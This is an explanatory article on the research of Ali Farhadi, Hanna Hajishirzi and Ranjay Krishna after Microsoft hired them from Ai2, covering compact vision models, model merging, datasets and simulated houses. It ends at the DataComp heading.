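# The research of Ali Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, and what it suggests about Microsoft's own AI models

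## The three hires and the terms needed to read their work

Ali Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna are University of Washington computer scientists whom Microsoft hired in March 2026. All three had also held senior posts at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle research nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded in 2014. Farhadi works mainly on computer vision, Hajishirzi on language, and Krishna on systems that handle images and language together. At Microsoft they joined the Superintelligence team, the part of Microsoft AI (MAI) that builds the company's own large models under Mustafa Suleyman. Microsoft has released a series of in-house models since June 2026, so readers can now compare them with the three researchers' earlier published work.

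### From Ai2 to Microsoft

On 12 March 2026, Ai2 told its staff of roughly 200 that Farhadi was stepping down as chief executive, and he left the next day. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that he and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, took over as interim chief executive. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, also left.

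On 23 March GeekWire reported that Farhadi, Hajishirzi, Krishna and Lebrecht were joining Suleyman's organisation, and that the three professors would keep their university posts. Only the week before, Hajishirzi and Krishna had represented Ai2 at Nvidia's GTC conference.

In May GeekWire counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the team behind OLMo, Ai2's family of open language models. The six new names were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. Labindex, an unofficial index of AI laboratories, describes Groeneveld as a lead author of OLMo and Soldaini as the lead on Dolma, the text collection Ai2 used to train the first OLMo models. By late August, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), Farhadi was running the Superintelligence team as a corporate vice president.

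Hilf attributed Farhadi's departure to cost. Farhadi wanted to do research on training models at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing, and the board had to weigh whether to spend philanthropic money competing at that scale. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," Hilf said.

GeekWire's unnamed sources added another cause, a change in Ai2's funding. Allen's company Vulcan funded Ai2 at first, followed by his estate, and the main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that follows Allen's instructions. The sources said that the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual grant with money for individual proposals, and that they expected it to favour practical applications over general-purpose open models. The two explanations fit together, since a very large training run is hard to pay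 for out of project grants. But the account of the fund's preferences is anonymous, and the fund's spokesperson said only that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that its wider strategies were still under development. One programme that the fund supports does match the description. The Allen Institute, a separate institute that Allen also founded, announced open AI models and datasets for biological design in *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*. So the fund still pays for open models, at least where they serve an application.

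Ai2 replied that little had changed. In March, Clark thanked those leaving and said that a "broad, experienced team" would continue the institute's $152 million, five-year project with the National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build open models for science. Hilf said that every programme planned for 2026 had its funding. In May a spokesperson referred to "a small number of departures" and pointed to a new computing cluster. Ten people out of about 200 is a small number, but that comparison is a poor measure of a loss concentrated in one team. Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at Ai2 and also left in 2026, wrote of a "rebuild" in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* (2026). Ai2 has continued to publish. On 1 December 2026 it released DR Tulu 2, a small research agent, with its data and code, according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*.

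### Three careers

Farhadi earned his doctorate at the University of Illinois in 2011 under David Forsyth, according to the Siebel School's *Ali Farhadi*, and became a professor at the University of Washington in 2012. He joined Ai2 in 2015 to start its computer vision team, which studied visual common sense, meaning what a picture implies about the actions and interactions in it. While there he co-founded Xnor.ai, a company that made neural networks small and fast enough to run inside a camera, a car or a drone. Apple bought it in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, and Farhadi led machine learning work at Apple until Ai2 brought him back as chief executive in July 2023. Microsoft already had a link to Ai2 then, because Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, sat on its board. Ai2 (2023) quoted Lee's praise when it announced the appointment. When Farhadi left Ai2, he cited more than 300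 models and other releases with over 33 million downloads, but those figures measure the institute's output under him and are poor evidence of his own research.

Hajishirzi grew up in Iran, studied at Sharif University of Technology and, like Farhadi, took her doctorate at Illinois. She and Farhadi are married. After postdoctoral posts at Carnegie Mellon University and Disney Research, she came to the University of Washington in 2012 as a research scientist. In 2018 she joined the faculty of its computer science school, the Allen School, full time and also started at Ai2. In welcoming her, the school (Allen School, 2018) credited her with leading work on GeoS, which solved geometry problems by reading both the text and the diagram, and BiDAF, which answered questions about a passage and outscored every earlier system on a standard test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. It also listed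 Skim-RNN, a network that saves computation by skimming unimportant words. At Ai2, she and Noah Smith, another University of Washington professor, jointly led OLMo and Tülu, the institute's post-training project. Her own page, *Hannaneh Hajishirzi*, also lists an interest in language models that retrieve documents while they work.

Krishna holds two bachelor's degrees from Cornell, in computer science and in electrical and computer engineering, and a master's and a doctorate from Stanford. His page on Neurotree, a genealogy of researchers, lists his Stanford advisers as Fei-Fei Li, who works on computer vision, and Michael Bernstein, who works on how people use computers. His research has stayed between those fields. At Ai2 he led the development of Molmo, a family of models that answer questions about images. According to his homepage, he directs Ai2's PRIOR team, which Farhadi previously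 led, and co-directs the university's RAIVN laboratory. Farhadi's old publication page refers readers to that laboratory for his recent papers, so a good part of the two men's records overlaps.

### How these models are built

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its parameters are the numbers in that chain that training adjusts. DR Tulu 2 is small by present standards, with four billion parameters. A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones.

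In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and if *p* is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Mid-training works in much the same way but is shorter and uses a smaller, better selection of data, often with longer documents. The resulting model continues text well but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and behave as its makers want. The distinction between these stages matters when assigning credit at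 Microsoft, because a company spokesperson told GeekWire that the Ai2 group was working on post-training as well as on the team's core mission.

Much of the skill in the earlier stages lies in choosing the data mixture, the proportions of code, web pages, mathematics and other data that the model sees. Researchers choose among mixtures largely by ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient and holds everything else fixed. For example, they might train two otherwise identical small models, one on a mixture with 10 per cent code and the other on a mixture with 20 per cent, and compare their scores on the same tests. A clean ablation is the best evidence in these papers that a particular choice caused an improvement. But running every comparison on the largest model would take too much compute, so researchers use small models and hope that the results carry over to larger ones.

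Two further techniques affect how much computing a model needs. In a mixture of experts, the network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token through only a few of them. If 64 equal experts hold 64 billion parameters in total and the router picks eight experts for each token, only eight billion of those parameters are used on that token. The active parameters largely determine the computing needed per token, while the total determines how much memory the model needs, so a single figure for "size" can overstate the computing or understate the memory. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually to pass a large model's ability to one that takes less computing to run. Those outputs may be finished answers or the full list of probabilities behind each token. In self-distillation, they come from an earlier version of the same model.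 The source of the outputs matters if a company wants to depend less on a supplier.

The term "open model" can mean either an open-weight model or a fully open one. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, or weights, and run or modify the model. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and evaluation tools, so other researchers can check how it was made or train it again. Ai2 built its reputation on fully open releases. Its *Who gets to understand AI* (2026) argues that without such access, fewer research teams can contribute and a few companies come to set the technical direction. As Ai2's chief executive, Farhadi made a similar case in a February 2025 interview headlined *AI nonprofit CEO says 'closed nature' of most artificial intelligence research hinders innovation*. Microsoft has not released its frontier models in this way, so outsiders have to rely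 on what the company chooses to report about the data behind them, whereas they can inspect the data behind an OLMo model.

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and produces text. Typically, one network turns the image into lists of numbers, and a connecting layer converts these into a form that a language model can process alongside text tokens. An image generator produces pictures instead.

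### Who did what on a paper

In most of computer science, the order of names on a paper reflects the authors' roles. The first author usually did the largest share of the experiments and writing, and is often a doctoral student. The last author is usually the senior researcher who supervised the work and found the money. Asterisks commonly mark authors who contributed equally. On *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, from 2020, Vivek Ramanujan and Mitchell Wortsman come first, each with an asterisk, and Farhadi is fourth of five. On RoboTHOR, a robotics paper from the same year in Farhadi's University of Washington publication list, twelve authors are listed alphabetically from Deitke to Yatskar, and Farhadi follows them, out of sequence, in the senior position. Deitke may therefore come first only because of the alphabet.

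A professor's publication list therefore also records the work of students. The Allen School credited Hajishirzi with leading BiDAF, and she is its last author. The first author is Minjoon Seo, a doctoral student she advised with Farhadi, according to the University of Washington's *Current Students*. Yizhong Wang, a student of Smith and Hajishirzi, worked on Self-Instruct and Tülu and, according to the University of Washington's *short bio* of him, co-led post-training for OLMo while still a student. The author list for Molmo2, the successor to Molmo, begins with Chris Clark, Jieyu Zhang, Zixian Ma and James Park, according to *Jae Sung (James) Park*. Zhang was Krishna's student, and Farhadi and Krishna were two of Park's three advisers.

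Hajishirzi reports more than 140 papers, and a bibliography database lists at least 162 under the name Ranjay Krishna between 2015 and 2025, well over one a month. Nobody personally runs the experiments for that many papers. Such a list shows good judgement about problems and people over many years, which is probably a large part of what a company wants when it hires a professor to lead research. It is weaker evidence that the professor could personally rebuild any one of the systems in those papers.

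Author lists are least useful for judging who contributed what to big model releases, whose papers carry dozens of names. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he "squeaked onto the papers" for the first OLMo by trying to be helpful and doing some basic post-training. He also thinks he gets more recognition than he deserves for Ai2's success. Accounts of who drove a project can differ without anyone being wrong. Lambert recalls rounding people up in the summer of 2024 for what became Tülu 3, to beat the post-training of Meta's Llama 3. In GeekWire's profile of Hajishirzi that December, Smith remembered her rallying the team to beat a rival model he would not name.

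Shared credit also tends to get lost when one news outlet repeats another's story. GeekWire described Hajishirzi as a co-lead of OLMo and a co-principal investigator on the $152 million science project. Smith is the principal investigator, and the University of Washington lists him as OLMo's other director. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, a short report based on GeekWire's, states that she "leads" both. She could easily get too much credit for Microsoft's models as well. If one of them resembles OLMo, Hajishirzi may be the reason, but Groeneveld and Soldaini moved to the same team, and Microsoft's other engineers could read everything Ai2 had published.

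## Benchmark experiments on fast and compact models

Farhadi's best-known research aims to get the same accuracy from less computation. Six papers from 2015 to 2023 contain most of its main ideas. All six report benchmark experiments, in which researchers compare a proposed method's accuracy or speed with that of rival methods on public tests. Farhadi is the last author on four, Hajishirzi is an author on two, and Krishna is an author on none.

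### YOLO: detecting objects in one pass

An object detector names the objects in a picture and draws a box around each one. In 2015 the most accurate detectors worked in stages. R-CNN, for example, proposed about 2,000 regions that might contain something, then ran a classifier on each and cleaned up the resulting boxes. It took more than 40 seconds per image. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) replaced the stages with a single network, YOLO, that produces every box and label at once.

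YOLO processes a picture in four steps:

1. The program resizes the picture to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells.
2. For each cell, the network outputs two candidate boxes. Five numbers describe a box: two for the position of its centre, two for its width and height, and one for confidence. The confidence should be zero if the cell contains no object. Otherwise it should equal the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover.
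3. For each cell, the network also outputs 20 class probabilities, one for each kind of object in the test. The figure for "dog" is the probability that an object is a dog, given that the cell contains an object.
4. The program multiplies each box's confidence by the class probabilities of its cell. A box with confidence 0.8 in a cell with a dog probability of 0.9 scores 0.72 as a dog. The program then drops low scores and removes duplicate boxes around the same object.

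Each cell yields 2 × 5 + 20 = 30 numbers, so the whole output is a 7 × 7 × 30 tensor, or block of numbers, that describes 98 boxes.

During training, the program matches each object to the cell that contains its centre. It then picks whichever of that cell's boxes overlaps the object more. The loss is a sum of squared errors. Most cells are empty, and their errors would otherwise outweigh those from the few cells that contain objects. Redmon and colleagues therefore multiplied position errors by 5 and the confidence errors of empty boxes by 0.5.

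"You Only Look Once" tests the YOLO detector on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs. It measures accuracy by mean average precision, on which a detector scores higher when it finds more of the objects in each class with fewer false alarms.

| Detector | Mean average precision (%) | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, larger version | 73.2 | 7 |
| Fast R-CNN | 70.0 | 0.5 |
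| YOLO | 63.4 | 45 |
| Faster R-CNN, smaller version | 62.1 | 18 |
| Fast YOLO | 52.7 | 155 |
| DPM, 30 Hz version | 26.1 | 30 |
| DPM, 100 Hz version | 16.0 | 100 |

The larger Faster R-CNN was about ten points more accurate than YOLO but ran at less than a sixth of the speed, and the smaller one was slower and slightly less accurate than YOLO. Some of the accuracy gap between YOLO and DPM, an older method that checks every position in the picture, may come from extra training data, because YOLO trained on photographs from 2007 and 2012 and the two DPM versions only on those from 2007.

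YOLO's most common mistake was putting a box in the wrong place. Fast R-CNN was almost three times as likely as YOLO to report an object where there was only background, which it did in 13.6 per cent of its top detections. Because the two systems made different mistakes, combining them helped. Rescoring Fast R-CNN's boxes with YOLO raised its best result from 71.8 to 75.0, whereas combining it with other versions of Fast R-CNN added at most 0.6. YOLO's accuracy also fell less on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. When detecting people in photographs, YOLO and R-CNN had similar average precision (59.2 and 54.2), but on Picasso's paintings YOLO scored 53.3 and R-CNN 10.4.

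Each grid cell could report only two boxes and one class, so YOLO did badly on small objects in groups, such as a flock of birds. Redmon and Farhadi replaced the 2015 network with two later versions, and other groups have continued the series. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still describes YOLO as one of the most widely used detectors for real-time work such as autonomous driving and video surveillance.

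### XNOR-Net: one bit per weight

YOLO needed a powerful graphics card to run at 45 frames per second. In *XNOR-Net*, Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016) tried to make image recognition run on phones and other small devices. AlexNet, the first convolutional network to succeed on the large ImageNet test, had 61 million parameters, took up 249 megabytes and needed 1.5 billion high-precision operations to classify one picture. Networks at the time usually stored each weight as a 32-bit number. Rastegari and colleagues cut each weight to one bit, +1 or −1, and added one shared scale for each filter, a group of weights that the network slides across the image.

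The derivation is short. Write a filter's *n* weights as a list *W*. The aim is to find a list *B* of +1s and −1s, and a positive scale α, so that α*B* comes as close as possible to *W*. The squared error is

J(B, α) = ‖W − αB‖² = α²n − 2α(W·B) + W·W

The first term is α²*n* because every entry of *B* squares to 1. Only the middle term depends on which signs *B* contains, so the error is smallest when *W·B* is largest. That happens when each entry of *B* has the same sign as the matching weight, which gives *B* = sign(*W*). *W·B* is then the sum of the absolute weights, Σ|*W*ᵢ|. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives 2α*n* − 2Σ|*W*ᵢ| = 0, and so

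α = (1/n) Σ|Wᵢ|

The best scale is the mean absolute weight.

For example, the four weights *W* = (0.6, −0.2, 0.3, −0.9) have signs (+1, −1, +1, −1). Their absolute values add up to 2.0, so α = 2.0 / 4 = 0.5. The approximation is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), with a squared error of 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.30. A scale of 0.4 or 0.6 would raise the error to 0.34.

With binary weights, a layer needs only additions and subtractions plus one multiplication by α. The full XNOR-Net also reduces the layer's inputs to signs and gives them their own scale. Multiplying two signs gives +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. A processor can do that with the logical operation XNOR and then count the matches, handling 64 pairs in one clock cycle. Reducing the inputs to signs adds a second approximation. For the inputs (2, 1, 1, −1), the exact result with the four weights above is 2.2. Binary weights alone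 give 1.5, and making the inputs binary too gives 1.25.

Rounding a finished network this way would lose too much accuracy, so Rastegari and colleagues rounded the weights during training. At each step they used the binary weights to compute the output and the corrections, but applied the corrections to a full-precision copy. A single correction is usually too small to flip a sign, so without the copy most corrections would have no effect. The developer can discard the copy after training.

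Binary weights need about 32 times less memory and, on their own, make a layer about twice as fast, although processors that multiply and add in a single step gain no speed. Rastegari and colleagues calculated that making the inputs binary too would speed up a typical layer 62 times, and they measured a speed-up of 58 times. But they timed only a single convolution, the sliding operation of one layer, and left out the time for allocating and reading memory. They also advised against making the first and last layers binary, because the gain there is small. A whole network therefore speeds up by less than 58 times.

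On ImageNet, which asks a network to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, they measured how often its first guess was right:

| Network | Full precision (%) | Binary weights (%) | Binary weights and inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6 | 56.8 | 44.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.3 | 60.8 | 51.2 |
| GoogLeNet variant | 71.3 | 65.5 | not reported |

The paper's headline result was that AlexNet lost no accuracy when only its weights were binary. The two more accurate networks lost 8.5 and 5.8 points. Rastegari and colleagues described networks with binary inputs as similar in accuracy to standard ones, but losses of 12 points on AlexNet and 18 on ResNet-18 do not support that. Their improvement over earlier binary methods is much better supported. BinaryNet, the closest rival, reached 27.9 per cent on AlexNet, compared with 44.2 for XNOR-Net. The scale α also had a large effect. In an ablation,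 AlexNet's accuracy with binary weights fell from 56.8 to 46.2 per cent when α was learned as an extra parameter during training instead of calculated from the formula.

Xnor.ai, the company Farhadi co-founded and Apple later bought, took the idea to market. According to a company release on the website of NGP Capital, an investment firm, Xnor.ai ran deep learning on $5 hardware in 2017 and on solar power in 2019. In May 2019 it launched AI2GO, which *Xnor Releases AI2GO* (2019) describes as a platform with more than a hundred trained models for devices such as dashboard cameras and remote sensors. VentureBeat's *xnor launches embedded ai platform ai2go* reported that developers could adjust settings such as memory use to suit the device. These announcements are good evidence that useful models could run on very cheap hardware, but they don't replace a controlled test of accuracy.

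Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have since replaced networks like AlexNet in most large systems. Engineers still compress weights, but more often to four or eight bits each than to one. Rastegari and colleagues had already given a formula that extends their method to any number of bits.

### Models nested inside models

A compressed network still has one fixed size. A developer whose models run on both phones and data-centre servers needs several sizes, and normally has to train or compress each one separately. Farhadi and Aditya Kusupati, a University of Washington researcher who also worked at Google, later looked for a way to get many sizes from one training run.

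They began with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a picture or a text, so that a search system can find similar items by comparing lists. Longer lists hold more detail but cost more to store and compare. Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, trained a network whose list still works when a developer cuts it short. The first 8 of its 2,048 numbers form a usable embedding, as do the first 16, the first 32 and so on, like the Russian dolls in the title. For one picture with embedding *z* and correct label *y*, the loss is

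Σₘ cₘ · L(W⁽ᵐ⁾ z₁:ₘ , y), with m = 8, 16, 32, …, 2048

Here *z*₁:ₘ means the first *m* numbers, *W*⁽ᵐ⁾ is a small classifier for that length, *L* is the usual classification loss, and *c*ₘ is the weight for each length, which is set to 1. The first eight numbers affect all nine terms of the sum, so training pushes the most broadly useful information into them.

On ImageNet, the shortened embeddings were at least as accurate as those from networks trained separately for each length. A program could also start with eight numbers from an embedding and use more only when its confidence in a prediction was low. This method reached 76.3 per cent accuracy with an average of about 37 numbers per picture, while an ordinary network needed 512, about 14 times as many.

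In search, the program compared the first 16 numbers of a query with those of 1.3 million stored pictures, kept the best 200, and ranked them using all 2,048 numbers. In theory this takes 128 times less arithmetic, and in practice it was 14 times faster with no loss of accuracy. On a harder set of 4.2 million pictures, the first pass needed 64 numbers, and the search was only about six times faster in practice.

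Other researchers have built on the method. *MIPIC* (2026) improves mainly the short embeddings. On one text-similarity test with a Qwen model, it scored 63.0 with embeddings of 16 numbers, compared with 59.4 for the original method. At 1,024 numbers, the original scored slightly higher. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the nesting to sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers use to break a model's internal activity into separate features.

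*MatFormer* (2023) moved the nesting from a model's output to its weights. The conference version, by Devvrit, Kudugunta and colleagues (2024), has eleven authors, with Hajishirzi eighth and Farhadi tenth. According to a note on the paper, Kusupati and Prateek Jain, both with Google addresses, led the project, so it is at least as much Google's work as the University of Washington's.

The method changes the feed-forward blocks of a transformer, which account for around 60 per cent of its size and computing. Each block passes its input *x* through a row of hidden neurons. In MatFormer, the *i*-th nested model uses only the first *m*ᵢ of them:

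FFNᵢ(x) = σ(x · W₁[0:mᵢ]ᵀ) · W₂[0:mᵢ]

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are the block's weight matrices, [0:*m*ᵢ] keeps their first *m*ᵢ rows, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. The experiments used four sizes: an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the neurons. Each training step picks one size at random and updates only the weights that size uses. After training, a developer can also choose a different size for each layer, which the researchers called Mix'n'Match. Four sizes across ten layers give 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, of which training optimised only four.

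In a language model with 850 million parameters, all four nested models predicted held-out text better than separately trained models of the same sizes. A mixed model used 55 per cent of the full model's computing and lost only about 1 per cent in accuracy. The nested models also behave alike, which helps with speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together. On one test, drafting with a separately trained small model sped up the large model by 10 per cent, and drafting with a nested one sped it up by up to 16 per cent. However, the training budget matched that of four separate models, so the smaller models require no extra training only if a developer would otherwise have trained all four.

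Google put the method into a product in June 2025. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) describes an open-weight model for phones in two sizes, E4B and E2B, with the smaller E2B trained inside E4B. E2B runs up to twice as fast. Developers can also extract intermediate sizes by narrowing the feed-forward blocks and skipping some layers. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* confirms that E4B contains E2B's parameters. Nesting only partly explains the small memory footprint, because a separate technique keeps many of the parameters out of the accelerator's memory. At launch, a running model could not yet switch between the two sizes to suit the device's load.

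### Combining models after training

Developers often fine-tune a model many times, meaning that they train it further on a particular task, each time with different settings. Normally they keep the best result and discard the others. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged them instead. If θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the complete lists of weights from these runs, and *S* is the set of runs in the mix, the "soup" is

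θ_S = (1/|S|) Σ θᵢ, summed over the runs i in S

The result is one model of the original size. An ensemble, the older way to combine models, runs all of them and averages their answers, so an ensemble of ten models takes ten times as much computation to run as one model.

Averaging works even though the average of two good networks is often a bad one. Here all the runs start from the same pre-trained weights, and if they don't move too far, they tend to end up in the same low-error region. Runs with high learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, can leave that region. The recommended greedy recipe therefore sorts the models by accuracy on held-out data, starts with the best, and adds each further model only if doing so doesn't lower the soup's accuracy.

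The first large test used 72 fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The best single copy scored 80.38 per cent on ImageNet, the average of all 72 scored 79.97, and a greedy soup of five scored 81.03. With a much larger vision model, a soup of 14 out of 58 copies reached 90.94 per cent, against 90.78 for the best single copy and 90.88 for the previous record. The margin was small and the new record lasted only months, but the soup also did better on altered and unusual pictures, scoring 85.02 against 84.68. Gains on text were less consistent, ranging from nothing to 0.7 points across four tasks for the language model BERT. Farhadi is eighth of eleven authors, and three others share the senior positions at the end of the list.

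Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, went from averaging to subtraction. Farhadi and Hajishirzi are the last two authors, and Marco Tulio Ribeiro was then at Microsoft Research. Subtracting a model's pre-trained weights from its fine-tuned weights gives a "task vector", the change that fine-tuning made:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pre-trained

A developer can then add this change to a model or subtract it by computing θ_new = θ + λτ, where λ sets the strength of the change and is negative for subtraction.

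Ilharco and colleagues made the language model GPT-2 Large less toxic by fine-tuning a copy on toxic comments and subtracting its task vector from the original. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Training the model directly to get worse at producing toxic text eliminated toxic outputs but raised perplexity above 10 billion, making the model unusable.

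Adding the vectors for different tasks combines their skills in one model. For pairs of image tasks, one merged model kept 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of two specialised ones. With all eight tasks together, the best merged model kept 91.2 per cent. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks point in nearly perpendicular directions, which may be why they interfere so little. Vectors can also make up for missing data. To help a model recognise sketches of lions, for example, researchers can add the vector for sketches of dogs to the one for photographs of lions, then subtract the one for photographs of dogs. Across four such cases, accuracy rose by 3.4 points on average, about as much as from labelling a hundred new examples.

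All of this requires models with the same architecture, and every experiment also used models that started from the same weights. Merging many tasks still lowers accuracy, and newer methods try to prevent that loss. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) changes only selected weights for each task. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) argues that current ways of combining vectors still fall short of the ideal of a merged model that matches every specialist.

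### From a benchmark to a trillion parameters

A benchmark experiment can show that a method works on a certain kind of model at a certain size, but not that it would work in a model with a trillion parameters. XNOR-Net's results varied even between networks of modest size. Binary weights lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by more than eight points but did not lower AlexNet's.

Only the MatFormer researchers directly tested how their method changes with scale. They trained language models from 78 million to 850 million parameters and fitted the formula loss = *a*(*ND*)ᵇ + *c*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. They called the fitted values for nested and ordinary models extremely similar, and concluded that the method should carry over to extremely large models. But *c*, the loss that remains however big the model gets, came out at 0.89 for ordinary models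 and 1.33 for nested ones. The three constants can trade off against one another in a fit over so narrow a range, so this gap is weak evidence that ordinary models would eventually have lower loss. For the same reason, the fit gives little support to the researchers' conclusion about extremely large models. Gemma 3n, with eight billion parameters in total, is less than ten times the largest size tested, while a trillion-parameter model would be nearly 1,200 times that size.

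Costs also change with size. Model soups require no extra training if a developer already has dozens of fine-tuned copies, as is normal for an image classifier. For a trillion-parameter model, making those copies could cost more than the improvement is worth. Such a model also takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it has to run across many chips, and moving data between them takes time that a test on one processor doesn't measure. At one bit per weight it would need only about 125 gigabytes, so extreme compression remains attractive. Finding out whether accuracy would hold requires a training run at or near that size. By Hilf's account, Farhadi wanted to do this kind of research and Ai2's board hesitated to fund it.

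## Datasets, simulated worlds and tests of visual understanding

The compression and merging papers describe changes to models, using existing data and tests. All three researchers have also worked on datasets and tests. This work suggests what they think models lack, because people rarely spend months building a dataset unless they think models are missing something that existing data can't teach or existing tests can't detect. Krishna was already doing this work as a doctoral student at Stanford.

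### Visual Genome: how the objects in a picture relate

In 2016 a good vision system could name the objects in a photograph but usually missed how they were interacting. In *Visual Genome*, Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016) described a model that captioned a picture "two men are standing next to an elephant". The caption left out the woman feeding the elephant and would have fitted many other pictures. To address this, they built a dataset of 108,249 photographs, each with a scene graph, a network that links the objects in a picture to their attributes and to each other.

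One of the photographs shows a man jumping over a yellow fire hydrant while a woman in shorts stands behind him. Its scene graph includes:

- **Objects:** man, woman, shorts and fire hydrant, each with a box around it.
- **Attributes:** yellow(fire hydrant) and standing(woman).
- **Relationships:** jumping over(man, fire hydrant), in(woman, shorts) and behind(woman, man).

The order inside the brackets matters, since chasing(dog, man) and chasing(man, dog) describe different events.

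More than 33,000 people produced these graphs over six months through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The researchers first ran 15 months of trials. When they asked directly for relationships, workers gave easy ones, such as a man wearing a shirt, so Krishna and colleagues asked for ordinary descriptions instead. One worker drew three boxes on a picture and wrote a phrase about each, then the next worker added three more, up to a total of 50. Software rejected phrases that were too similar to earlier ones for the same picture or to the 100 most common phrases in the collection. Other workers then identified the objects, attributes and relationships in each phrase. If two phrases mentioned the same hydrant, workers confirmed the match and the software merged the two entries. The researchers kept most items only if at least two of three other workers judged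 them correct.

The average picture has 21 objects, 18 relationships and 42 descriptions, and the collection has 1.7 million questions with answers. It contains more than 13,000 different relationships. Krishna and colleagues compared it with an earlier dataset on the same problem, made by Farhadi and Mohammad Amin Sadeghi in 2011, which had 17 different relationships. The photographs came from the picture-sharing site Flickr, so people and sports are over-represented, and skiing is the most common category.

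Krishna and colleagues designed the collection to train and test systems that caption pictures, search for them or answer questions about them. Other Stanford researchers later used its scene graphs to generate the questions in GQA, a large test of visual reasoning.

### Simulated houses

In 2017, Farhadi's group at Ai2 released AI2-THOR, a set of simulated rooms that runs on a video-game engine. The group made it to study systems that act as well as look, which photographs alone don't allow. A program, called the agent, receives the view from where it stands and chooses an action, such as moving forward, turning, or picking something up. The simulator works out the physical result and returns the next view. In a common task, the agent has to find a named kind of object, such as a television.

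Researchers count how often the agent succeeds, and also how directly it got there:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

*N* is the number of attempts, *S*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and *p*ᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that walks ten metres to a television five metres away scores 0.5 for that attempt.

Artists had designed AI2-THOR's rooms by hand, and the main set had only 120. Agents learned the peculiarities of those rooms and did badly elsewhere. In *ProcTHOR*, Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that generates houses. Given a specification, such as one bedroom, one bathroom, a kitchen and a living room, it draws an outer wall, divides the space into rooms and adds doors and lighting. It then furnishes the rooms from a library of 1,633 objects, following rules about what belongs where,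 so that a fridge stands against a wall and a dining table comes with chairs. A workstation with four graphics cards generated 10,000 houses in an hour.

Deitke and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of houses to measure the effect of variety. They trained each agent until it succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts in its training houses, then tested it in four environments it had never seen. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

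| Training houses | AI2-THOR rooms | RoboTHOR apartments | Artist-designed houses | Scans of real houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 18.6 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 53.0 | 33.1 | 17.2 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 64.9 | 44.5 | 27.0 | 9.7 |

Deitke and colleagues concluded that performance improves with more training houses. This was true in the three environments that artists or engineers had designed, but in scans of real houses, training on 10,000 generated houses was no better than training on 100. The generated houses probably differed from real ones in ways that adding more of them could not correct. They were still a useful starting point. In the main experiments, further training on the scans raised an agent's success rate in them from 9 to 53 per cent, close to the best rival's 54. On the RoboTHOR challenge, an agent trained only on generated houses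 succeeded 55 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the previous best, which had trained on RoboTHOR itself.

Farhadi is ninth of the eleven authors. He and Matt Deitke, the first author, later worked on Objaverse, a collection of more than 800,000 3D objects with descriptions, released in December 2022. A 2023 successor has over ten million. Researchers use these objects to furnish simulated worlds and to train models that generate 3D shapes.

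### DataComp: a contest in choosing data

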